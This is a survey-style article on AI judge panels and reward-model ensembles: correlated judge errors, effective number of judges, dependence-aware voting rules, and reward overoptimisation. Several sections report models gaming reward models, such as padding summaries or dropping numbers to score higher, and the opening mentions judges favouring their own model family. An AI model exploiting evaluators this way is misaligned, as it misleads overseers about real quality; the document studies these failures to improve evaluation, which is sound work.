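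The same calculation would work for AI judges, with developers' model families as the suspected groups. However, it needs an honest majority, and a low p-value shows only that a group of judges moves results in its own favour. Members of one model family could do this because they prefer the same style. To find out whether they had colluded, the organiser would have to hide the judges' scores from one another and check whether those scores still depended on who else was judging.

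## Shared errors and the effective number of judges

AI judges that never see each other's scores can still give the same wrong verdict on the same answer. A panel corrects individual mistakes only if these shared errors are uncommon. Condorcet's 1785 theorem, the classic argument for panels, assumes that they occur no more often than they would by chance.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose a group chooses between two options by majority vote, and one of them is correct. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, give Condorcet's two premises:

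1. Voters are right or wrong independently of one another.
2. Each voter is right with the same probability $p$, which is greater than one half.

If both hold, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and its chance of being right approaches 100 per cent as it grows. For an odd number of voters $n$, that chance is

$$P_n=\sum_{m=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{m}p^m(1-p)^{n-m}.$$

If three voters are each independently right 70 per cent of the time, all three are right in 34.3 per cent of cases and exactly two in 44.1 per cent, so the majority is right in 78.4 per cent. That figure rises to 83.7 per cent with five voters, 90.1 per cent with nine and 98.3 per cent with 25.

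AI judges differ in accuracy, so the second premise does not strictly hold. The majority in a very large group is still almost certain to be right if the judges' average accuracy stays above one half, but in a small panel weak judges can outvote a strong one. If one judge is right 90 per cent of the time and two others 60 per cent, their majority is right only 79 per cent of the time, even if all three err independently. The first premise is a more serious problem for AI panels.

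### When every judge reads the same text

Independence can fail even when judges have no contact with each other. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that Condorcet's theorem would fit jurors who each had a separate piece of evidence. Real jurors all see the same evidence, which can mislead all of them. For example, if the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, adding jurors does not protect that person from a wrongful conviction.

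In their model, the evidence points to the truth with probability $m$, and each juror independently interprets it correctly with probability $p$. The majority is right if it correctly interprets sound evidence or misinterprets misleading evidence, so its chance of being right is

$$m\,P_n+(1-m)(1-P_n).$$

If $m$ is 0.9 and $p$ is 0.7, one juror is right 66 per cent of the time and a majority of nine is right 82 per cent of the time. Adding jurors brings the figure closer to 90 per cent but never above it, because the evidence is sound only 90 per cent of the time.

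AI judges are in the same position because they all read the same answer. A fluent answer with an invented citation misleads every judge that can't look the citation up. The real limit may be lower than in this model, because judges with similar training data may also misinterpret sound evidence in the same way.

When the theorem is applied to one item at a time, the evidence is fixed and the judges' remaining errors may well be independent, but the second premise fails. Dietrich and Spiekermann explain that this is because each judge is more likely to be wrong than right on a misleading item. Adding judges makes the wrong verdict on that item more certain. Their revised theorem assumes that items on which judges do well are at least as common as items on which they do equally badly. Under that assumption, larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones, but they don't approach certainty.

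### Counting effective judges

The effective number of judges expresses how much information remains when errors overlap. Record each judge's verdict on an item as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose these records have the same variance $v$ for every judge and an average correlation $r$ between pairs of judges. The average of $k$ judges then has variance

$$\frac{v}{k}\,\bigl[1+(k-1)\,r\bigr].$$

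The average of $n$ independent judges has variance $v/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,r}.$$

The effective number of judges is $k$ when $r$ is 0 and falls to 1 when $r$ is 1. For nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391, the formula gives $9/(1+8\times0.391)=9/4.128$, or 2.18 effective judges.

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by $k$ shows what happens as the panel grows:

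$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{r+(1-r)/k}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{1}{r}.$$

With $r=0.391$, the ceiling is about 2.6 effective judges, however many the panel has.

| Judges on the panel | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 25 | 100 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective judges at $r=0.391$ | 1.00 | 1.68 | 1.95 | 2.18 | 2.41 | 2.52 | 2.56 |

The calculation assumes that the added judges are as correlated with the panel as the existing ones. A judge of a different kind would lower $r$ and raise the ceiling. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, had already derived such limits for information sources in general and called the upper bounds "remarkably low".

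Ignoring the correlation between judges can make a benchmark result look more certain than it is. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ten judges with an average correlation of 0.21 amounted to about 3.5 independent ones. The ten judges cast 1,000 votes on each sample of 100 pairs of responses. On one type of question, a test that treated every vote as a separate observation found a significant difference in 79 per cent of samples, while a test that treated each pair as one observation found one in only 52 per cent. Benchmark organisers can avoid this error by counting pairs rather than votes.

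### Nine judges and about two effective votes

The 0.391 figure comes from "Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes", a May 2026 paper by Kohli, a researcher at Apple. Its panel had nine judges from seven model families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

The main task was to decide how two sentences relate. For example, "a man plays guitar on stage" implies "a musician is performing", contradicts "the stage is empty", and neither implies nor contradicts "the man is famous". Two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, use these three relations as labels. In a third, AlphaNLI, judges choose the better of two explanations for an event. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each dataset, split equally among items on which people disagreed little, moderately and a lot. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the most common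 label served as the correct answer.

To estimate how well independent judges would do, Kohli measured how often each judge confused one label with another at each of three levels of human disagreement. Kohli then simulated each judge's vote 10,000 times per item, drawing it at random according to those rates and independently of the other judges' votes. The simulated judges had the real judges' individual weaknesses but no shared errors beyond those that came from the level of human disagreement.

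The last column of the table comes from an additional test on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two responses. Accuracy is in per cent.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the real panel | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Accuracy of the simulated panel | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |
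| Shortfall in percentage points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 | 6.8 |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |

On the three main datasets, the panel scored 8 to 22 points below the simulation. The best single judge matched the panel on MNLI and beat it on the other datasets.

The judges tended to make errors on the same items. On MNLI, all nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. Nine independent judges with the same average accuracy would all be right on about 29 items and all be wrong on fewer than one.

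Unanimity was therefore much weaker evidence than it would have been from independent judges. The panel was right on 90.9 per cent of the 319 MNLI items on which all the judges agreed, whereas independent judges would have been right on more than 99.9 per cent. Unanimity was still informative, because the panel was right on only 63.1 per cent of the items where at least one judge disagreed.

Changing the prompt's wording, the order of the labels or the randomness of the output hardly affected the result. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2 per cent. Leaving out Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors closely matched those of Claude and GPT-4o, raised accuracy by 1.3 points.

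The simulated figure of 94 per cent probably makes the MNLI shortfall look somewhat too large. Kohli predicted accuracy separately for each level of agreement among the judges, then weighted each prediction by how often the real panel reached that level. The real judges were unanimous far more often than independent judges would be, so this weighting gives extra weight to the items where predicted accuracy is highest.

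A simpler calculation uses only the judges' average accuracy, which was 67.5 per cent. A panel of nine independent judges with that accuracy would be right about 87 per cent of the time if all their errors favoured the same wrong label, and about 94 per cent if the errors split evenly between the two wrong labels. The shortfall is then between 15 and 22 points, which is still large.

### Disputed answers, older models and human panels

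Some of the errors that the judges share may be defensible readings, because the correct answer in the three main datasets is only the one most people chose, and Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagree. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the most disputed third. On average, 35 per cent of the people had chosen the same label as the panel.

However, disputed items don't explain the whole result. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the effective number of the nine judges was still only 2.67. It was even lower on RewardBench, which has more definite answers.

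Several of the judges were already old when the study appeared, but newer models can also share errors. "Agreement Overstates Evidence" tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from a newer version of RewardBench. Each judge was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.41 independent judges.

As with the RoPoLL panels, some of that correlation may come from mistakes in the reference answers. If 4 per cent of them are wrong, judges with a measured accuracy of 92 per cent will show a correlation of about 0.43 even if their own errors are independent. Such mistakes are a real possibility. Kohli avoided the newer RewardBench on the grounds that AI models had supplied some of its reference answers.

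The study tested the effect of such mistakes by reversing up to 10 per cent of the reference answers, which raised the correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226. But it ran this test on its ten weaker judges, which were already wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so a few bad reference answers made little difference. The newer models have not been shown to be more independent than the old ones, and it is uncertain how much less independent they are.

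The comparison with the best single judge is also a tougher test of the panel than it sounds, because the best judge varied by dataset, as it did with the Panel of LLM Evaluators. Qwen3-32B was best on MNLI, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best on SNLI and RewardBench. A judge picked at random for MNLI would have scored 67.5 per cent on average, 4.5 points less than the panel.

People don't judge independently either. Kohli estimated that ten human labels for the same item carried as much information as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. That is about twice the figure for the AI panel, though that panel had only nine members. The comparison also favours people because the correct answer is defined as the one most of them gave. Their majority is therefore never counted as wrong, even on items where all nine AI judges disagree with it.

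### Errors within and across model families

Repeated votes by the same model add the least. In their July 2026 audit of judge upgrades, Yang and colleagues sampled single models several times on the LLMBar pairs. The samples' errors correlated at 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models. Five votes at a correlation of 0.95 count as 1.04 independent votes, and five at 0.68 count as 1.34.

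They also predicted how accurate such a panel's majority would be. They let a model's chance of being right vary from item to item instead of fixing it, with more variation when the correlation is higher. (The chances follow a beta distribution with mean $p$ and parameters that sum to $1/r-1$.) At a correlation near 1, the model is almost always right on some items and almost always wrong on the others, so repeating the vote changes little. The prediction's typical error was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 when the votes were assumed to be independent.

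Panels that combined different models also did worse than independent judges would have done, but Yang and colleagues gave no correlations for them. Kohli reported a correlation of 0.437 between the two OpenAI models and 0.435 between the two Llama models, compared with an average of 0.389 for pairs from different families. The three highest correlations were all between models from different families, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.603. The lowest, at 0.161, was between Gemini and Llama 4 Scout. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number of judges fell to 1.93.

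Different developers therefore don't guarantee different errors. Mixing them dilutes same-family preference but may give little protection against mistakes that all their models make.

Correlations between errors can't show whether judges share a misconception or merely find the same items hard. Multiple-choice questions help separate the two, because a hard question makes models fail together but doesn't by itself make them choose the same wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, they did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. Among 349 models on another, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

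After controlling for accuracy and other features, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company on the larger leaderboard agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often, and two models with the same architecture 7.6 points more often. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even across companies. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

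Shared misconceptions distort rankings as well as verdicts. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, models less accurate than the marker scored too high, because wrong answers that matched the marker's counted as correct. More accurate models scored too low, because they lost marks for correct answers to questions the marker had got wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent, but some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, so no voting rule could be expected to reach that figure.

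Mixing strong and weak judges seems to be the most promising way to lower the correlation. In "Agreement Overstates Evidence", leading proprietary models and small open ones had an average error correlation of only 0.07. Part of the reason is that a difference in error rates limits how high the correlation can be. If one judge is wrong on 11 per cent of items and another on 34 per cent, their error correlation can't exceed 0.49, even if the weaker judge makes all of the stronger judge's errors. The measured value is still far below that limit.

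Adding five small open models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.88 to 3.83, but raised the majority's accuracy only from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent. The trio of GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3 per cent with an effective number of 1.41. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the mixed panel was more accurate than the trio, with 71.3 per cent against 68.0. The effective number measures how precise an average is, not how accurate the judges are, so it is a poor guide for choosing between panels of different quality.

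### Voting rules that allow for dependence

If judges err independently, the best rule is a weighted vote in which more accurate judges count for more. When the two verdicts are equally likely beforehand and a judge has probability $p$ of being right whichever one is correct, its vote multiplies the odds of its verdict by $p/(1-p)$, or by 4 for a judge who is right 80 per cent of the time.

This rule goes wrong when two judges are near copies. Suppose judges A and B are each right 80 per cent of the time but always vote the same way, and judge C is right 85 per cent of the time and errs independently of them. A and B vote to pass an answer and C votes to fail it. If all three are treated as independent, the odds that the answer deserves to pass are $4\times4/5.67$, or 2.8 to 1, which is a 74 per cent chance. But B's vote adds no information to A's, so the correct odds are $4/5.67$, which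 is a 41 per cent chance, and the panel should fail the answer.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, extend this correction to whole panels. An Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets, gives the probability of a whole pattern of votes. Let $J_j$ be 1 or 0 according to judge $j$'s vote, and let $y$ be the true label. Then

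$$P(J\mid y)\;\propto\;\exp\Bigl(\sum_j h_j^{(y)}J_j+\sum_{j<k}W_{jk}^{(y)}J_jJ_k\Bigr).$$

The number $h_j$ reflects how readily judge $j$ votes 1. $W_{jk}$ is positive if judges $j$ and $k$ tend to vote 1 together, and negative if they tend not to. Comparing the probability of the votes under the two labels gives a score, and the rule chooses label 1 if the score is at least zero:

$$b_0+\sum_j a_jJ_j+\sum_{j<k}b_{jk}J_jJ_k .$$

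Here $b_{jk}$ is the difference between $W_{jk}$ under label 1 and under label 0. If two judges depend on each other equally under both labels, their pair term disappears. If that holds for all pairs, the rule is again a weighted vote, with weights and a threshold estimated from a model that allows for this dependence. If the dependence differs between labels, agreement between two judges is evidence about the label beyond their individual votes.

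The paper uses an example with three judges, two of them very similar, to illustrate the danger of assuming independence. One of the similar judges votes 0, and the other two judges vote 1. A rule that accounts for how often each judge votes 1 under each label, but assumes independence, gives label 1 a probability of 96.8 per cent. The true probability is 3.8 per cent, because this pattern of votes is 25 times as likely under label 0.

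The example is extreme, however, because the two similar judges are usually wrong. They vote 1 more than 90 per cent of the time when the true label is 0, and less than 30 per cent of the time when it is 1. Few real panels would include such judges.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that a rule which assumes independence can keep making errors however many judges vote, even if each judge is better than chance. For example, a very large panel might screen comments for toxicity. On harmless comments, a moderate majority votes "harmless". On toxic comments, nearly all the judges vote "toxic" or, less often, nearly all vote "harmless". A weighted vote misclassifies every toxic comment that nearly all the judges call harmless. A rule that has learned the pattern treats near-unanimity in either direction as a sign of toxicity, and its error rate falls towards zero as the panel grows.

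This recovery is possible only because near-unanimous "harmless" verdicts are always wrong in the example. In Kohli's panel, unanimous verdicts were right 90.9 per cent of the time, so a rule that reversed them would usually replace a right verdict with a wrong one. How much a better rule can recover depends on how different wrong agreement looks from right agreement.

It apparently did to some extent in the paper's experiments. Six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, two Llama 4 models and DeepSeek-R1, decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a summary was accurate. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

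| Rule | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80 | 69 | 60 |
| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 82 | 72 | 61 |
| Ising model, same dependence for both labels | 88 | 77 | 64 |
| Ising model, dependence differs by label | 90 | 79 | 68 |

The rules were fitted to the votes, without correct answers, by repeatedly guessing the answers and re-estimating how the judges vote. The fitting used 1,000 to 3,000 items per task. A smaller benchmark may not have enough data, because the number of pairs of judges grows quickly as judges are added. With two labels, the fullest model has 42 values of $h$ and $W$ to estimate for six judges and 90 for nine.

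### Why standard weighting recovered so little

Kohli was much more pessimistic, finding that standard weighting closes at most 11 per cent of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one. The results are compatible, because the standard methods in that study assume that judges err independently. One method weights judges by their accuracy, and the other, the Dawid–Skene method from 1979, estimates each judge's pattern of errors from the votes. They correspond to the weighted vote in the table above, which gained only 1 to 3 points over a simple majority. The larger gains came from modelling the dependence between judges' errors.

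Kohli tested one rule that uses the correlations, giving less weight to judges whose errors overlap with others'. On RewardBench, it raised accuracy from 92.7 to 94.1 per cent, closing 20.6 per cent of the gap, but on AlphaNLI accuracy fell from 88.7 to 86.2 per cent. The rule applies the same weights to every item, so it can't account for agreement meaning different things under different labels. Its failure on AlphaNLI therefore doesn't rule out the Ising approach.

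Kohli's claim that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from 2.2 effective ones is therefore too strong if it is meant to cover every voting rule. The effective number limits the precision of an average, but a voting rule can also use the pattern of agreement between judges, which an average discards. Nobody has yet run the Ising rule on Kohli's nine judges, and Balasubramanian and colleagues did not simulate an independent panel, so it is unclear how much of the gap between correlated and independent judges their method would close.

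The same gains may not appear everywhere. "Agreement Overstates Evidence" tested two rules for selecting the panel verdicts most likely to be correct. One discounts agreement between judges with correlated errors. The other counts only support from outside a group of judges with a known weakness, here a strong order bias. When the researchers reversed reference answers so that the errors lay mostly within that group, the second rule selected correct verdicts 2 to 5 percentage points more often than a simple count of votes. The first rule did no better than the count and was 3.3 points worse at the highest error rate.

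In that experiment the overall correlation was misleading. As the majority became less reliable, the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the effective number of judges calculated from it rose from 3.4 to 6.0. On eight real datasets about factual accuracy, neither rule beat a plain majority vote. An organiser should therefore try a dependence-aware rule on items with trusted answers before relying on it.

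A rule that uses only the judges' votes cannot correct every shared error. On MNLI, Kohli's panel was unanimously right on 290 items and unanimously wrong on 29. Because every judge agreed in both groups, the pattern of agreement does not distinguish them, and identifying the 29 errors requires information from outside the panel.

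## Reward heads and judges under optimisation

On a benchmark, a judge's error does harm only as often as the models happen to give responses that trigger it. But selecting responses for their scores, or training a model to earn higher ones, favours any response that the judges overrate, including kinds that were once very rare.

Suppose a judge gives the top score to one bad response in 1,000 and scores everything else correctly. If each question gets one response, the mistake affects 0.1 per cent of the results. If a program instead generates 1,000 responses to each question and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that the same judge overrates at least one of them is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or 63 per cent.

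### Best-of-K selection and overoptimisation

The program in this example uses best-of-K selection. It generates $K$ candidate responses, scores them all and returns the highest-scoring one, leaving the language model unchanged. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Under either method, overoptimisation means the judge's score keeps rising after real quality has stopped rising or begun to fall.

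Researchers measure the amount of optimisation by how far the new distribution of responses has moved from the original model's, using a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For best-of-K selection it is at most

$$\log K-\frac{K-1}{K},$$

which is 1.8 for 16 candidates and 8.4 for 12,500.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced what is now the usual experiment. A large "gold" reward model stands in for human judgment and labels the data for training smaller "proxy" reward models. Researchers then optimise responses against a proxy and use the gold model to check whether the responses really improve. The gold score followed a predictable curve as the KL divergence from the starting model grew. Penalising this divergence, a common precaution, did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence. *Revisiting scaling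 laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) added the amount of preference data to a formula for this kind of curve. With a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, the formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation.

A gold model is still a reward model, so these experiments can't detect faults that it shares with the proxies. Questions with checkable answers avoid that problem. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small Llama model write up to 512 answers to each question, then selected the one that a reward model scored highest. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose to 79.3 per cent with more answers, then fell to 71.5 per cent at 512. On harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3 per cent to 1.7 per cent at 512.

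### Mean, minimum and a penalty for disagreement

Researchers call a panel of reward models an ensemble. The hope is that a response which fools one member won't fool the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three aggregation rules that have since become standard: the mean, the minimum and a penalised rule, which lowers the mean when the members disagree. If the $n$ members give the scores $r_1,\dots,r_n$, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the penalised rule gives

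$$\mu-\lambda\sigma^2 ,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose three reward models give response A the scores 9, 9 and 1, and response B the scores 5, 5 and 5. Choosing by the mean selects A (6.33 against 5), while choosing by the minimum selects B (5 against 1). A's scores have a variance of 14.2 and B's have zero variance, so the penalised rule selects B if $\lambda$ is more than about 0.09.

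As with any lone dissenter, the right choice depends on whether the third model has noticed a real fault or malfunctioned.

The minimum and the penalty also need scores on a common scale. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. It could add ten points to all its scores for a prompt without changing any preference. The mean would still rank the responses in the same order, but the minimum would probably never come from that model, and the variance would mainly measure the offset. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, therefore trained their reward models to keep the average of the two scores in each comparison near zero.

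### One expression behind the three rules

In June 2026, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that all three rules follow from one expression. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They treat the true reward as uncertain, with each member's score equally likely to be right. An imaginary adversary then shifts probability towards the low scores, but pays a cost of $b$ times the KL divergence from the original probabilities. If the adversary does as much harm as the cost makes worthwhile, the response is worth

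$$\tilde r=-b\,\log \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{-r/b}\bigr]=-b\,\log\Bigl(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{-r_i/b}\Bigr).$$

For response A and $b=2$, the three exponentials are 0.011, 0.011 and 0.607. Their average is 0.210, the logarithm of that is −1.56, and multiplying by −2 gives about 3.1. Equivalently, the adversary puts 96 per cent of the probability on the score of 1, which lowers the expected score to 1.28, and the penalty for the shift adds 1.84. Response B still gets 5, because its three scores are equal and shifting probability between them does not change the expected score, so B ranks above A.

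When $b$ is very large, shifting probability is too expensive and the result is the mean. When $b$ is close to zero, it costs almost nothing and the result is the minimum. For fairly large $b$, the expression is approximately

$$\tilde r\approx\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2b},$$

which is the penalised rule with $\lambda=1/(2b)$. The approximation is exact if the possible rewards follow a normal distribution. The table applies both versions to response A.

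| $b$ | Exact expression | Penalised rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.26 | 6.26 |
| 10 | 5.57 | 5.62 |
| 5 | 4.80 | 4.91 |
| 2 | 3.13 | 2.78 |
| 1 | 2.10 | −0.78 |
| 0.5 | 1.55 | −7.89 |

The exact expression ranks A above B when $b$ is above about 5.8. Its value never falls below the lowest score, but the penalised rule's value can. With $b=1$, the penalised rule gives A a value of −0.78, although no reward model scored it below 1, and would rank it behind a response that scored 0, 0 and 0. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the penalised rule for small ensembles, because the finer shape of the distribution is hard to estimate from a few scores. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71 per cent with five members.

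Uncertainty alone does not justify pessimism. The same paper uses a standard Bayesian argument, without an adversary, to derive a mirror image of the expression, $b\log\mathbb{E}[e^{r/b}]$. This version rewards disagreement and gives A 8.2 points when $b=2$. The case for the pessimistic version is that an optimiser behaves rather like an adversary, since it seeks out responses whose scores are too high.

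None of this helps against a bad response that scores 9, 9 and 9. Its mean and minimum are both 9, its variance is zero, and the expression gives 9 for every value of $b$.

### Five reward models on one base

Coste and colleagues built each ensemble from five copies of the same pretrained language model. They trained the copies on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting values of the scoring output and the order of the training data. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled the comparisons. In one version of the experiment, they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

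With correct labels, final performance in best-of-K selection from up to 12,500 candidates was about 30 per cent higher with an ensemble than with an average single reward model, whichever rule the ensemble used. With the reversed labels, the gain was up to 75 per cent, and using the mean led to overoptimisation, but using the minimum or the penalised rule did not.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning. The two cautious rules reduced it, but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which substantially lowered the final gold score.

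The experiment probably overstates how well ensembles work. Randomly reversed labels have no consistent direction, so reward models with different seeds may fit them differently, and a cautious rule can use their disagreement. But human annotators also share tastes, which any reward model trained on their labels can learn, whatever its seed.

### Why separate pretraining helps

Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, used real preference data for two of their three tasks and made the ensemble members more different from one another. They pretrained five language models from scratch, changing only the random seed, which also changed the sample of text each model saw. They then fine-tuned each one into a reward model five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size.

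On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, they agreed with human preferences on a summarisation task an average of 71.4 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

The reward models differed much more on responses that one of them had selected. Reward models with the same pretraining as the selector also overrated its choices, while those with different pretraining scored them significantly lower. Given the same 16 candidates, two reward models with different pretraining picked different winners more than half the time. Fine-tuning apparently preserves much of a model's internal representation of text, so reward models built on the same pretrained model keep many of the same blind spots.

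This affected the quality of the selected summaries. The table shows how often an evaluator preferred them to the original model's summaries when the ensembles averaged their members' scores.

| Selector | Preferred to the original (%) |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3 |
| Five reward models on one pretrained base | 87.3 |
| Five separately pretrained reward models | 90.0 |

The evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same data as the selectors, so it may have shared some of their errors. The researchers repeated the comparison with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on the preference data. Its ratings also favoured ensembles, but showed more overoptimisation under reinforcement learning.

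The choice of rule mattered less than the choice of members. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. This is compatible with the results of Coste and colleagues, whose cautious rules clearly beat the mean in best-of-K selection only after the researchers reversed some of the labels.

Even the separately pretrained ensembles had faults that reinforcement learning could exploit. A model trained for helpfulness came to write about half its answers as lists, compared with 8 per cent in the preference data. One trained to summarise doubled the length of its summaries and copied longer passages from the source. Another, trained for factual accuracy, learned to write short summaries with few numbers, presumably because a summary with little information contains few errors.

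Disagreement within the ensemble was not a useful warning sign in any of these cases. Reward models tend to disagree about responses near the boundary between good and bad. But optimisation moves responses far from the models' training data, where the models can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

### Several heads on one network

Pretraining five models takes a lot of compute, and putting several reward heads on one network takes much less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared a single 1.3-billion-parameter model that had three reward heads with three complete reward models of the same size. Under reinforcement learning, both reached similar gold scores, and the heads did better than a single reward model. The heads needed only one pass through the training data, while the complete models had three.

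The complete models in that comparison apparently shared a pretrained base, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of this kind are weaker than ensembles of separately pretrained models. Heads therefore look like a good substitute for several fine-tuned copies of one model. They are unlikely to match separately pretrained models, because they share every layer except the last, and none of them can use a feature of a response that the shared layers fail to represent.

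### Judges from four developers

Models from different developers should have less in common than five models that differ only in their random seeds. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a test with four evaluators from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. They scored a model's solutions to mathematics problems while the model trained on those scores. The Qwen evaluator was the model being trained, and the other three stayed fixed.

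The reward was the average of the logarithms of the probabilities that the four evaluators gave to the answer "Yes". A single evaluator that gave "Yes" a low probability therefore had considerable influence, more than if the probabilities themselves had been averaged. For example, if three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 90 per cent and the fourth gives it 1 per cent, the average logarithm corresponds to 29 per cent, while the plain average is 68 per cent.

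Accuracy on GSM8K improved at first. With longer training, the ensemble's reward kept rising while accuracy fell, as it had with a single evaluator. The ensemble only made the reward smoother. The evaluators were small, and better ones might have delayed the fall in accuracy, but the result shows that using evaluators from different developers doesn't by itself prevent overoptimisation.

### Using disagreement as a warning

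Several newer methods use the disagreement between reward models to decide how far to trust a score. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models with the same settings and data and found that they gave widely different scores to one short factual answer. In a toy problem with three possible responses, optimising against noisy scores made the model worse in 39 per cent of trials. This fell to 0.15 per cent when the optimisation accounted for how noisy each response's score was.

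However, the noise in the toy problem centres on the true reward and is independent across responses, so the optimiser has no systematic error to exploit. In some of the paper's experiments with real language models, a judge gave each response a range of scores, and the researchers took the middle of that range as the true reward. Those experiments therefore do not test for errors that affect the judge's whole range.

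Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, applied the minimum to a method that trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. They trained several versions of a model on separate parts of the data. When answering a prompt, the system favours responses to which every version assigns a reasonably high probability.

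For a finite set of prompts and responses, the trained model is provably nearly as good, given enough data, as any way of responding that the data covers well. The method also did better than standard preference training on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. But the proof assumes that the preference labels reflect true quality apart from random error, so the guarantee covers gaps in the data but not a consistent bias in the labels.

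A single, better reward model can also beat an ensemble. Fu and Xue (*UMM-RM*, 2026) trained a reward model whose layers contained eight parallel components, then merged them into one ordinary network. Under reinforcement learning, the stronger merged models generally reached higher gold scores than ensembles of four reward models that combined scores by the mean, the minimum or the penalised rule. All of these reward models were weak, though. On one set of human judgments about helpfulness, the ensembles agreed with people on about 55 per cent of pairs and the best merged model on 57.6 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The merged models' gold scores also declined after their peak, but less sharply than a standard reward model's.

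### When pessimism backfires

Cautious rules can steer a search towards errors that all the judges share. Suppose a good response scores 9, 9 and 7 because one reward model underrates it, and a bad response scores 8, 8 and 8 because all three overrate it. The mean ranks the good response higher, by 8.33 to 8. The minimum ranks the bad response higher, by 8 to 7, and so does the penalised rule with $\lambda=0.5$, by 8 to 7.89. Any penalty for disagreement favours responses that every judge overrates equally.

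Yu and colleagues penalised unusual responses instead of disagreement. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary responses. The network's prediction error is larger when a response is unlike the ordinary ones, so they subtracted a multiple of that error from the response's score. With 512 candidates, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 71.5 to 81.1 per cent.

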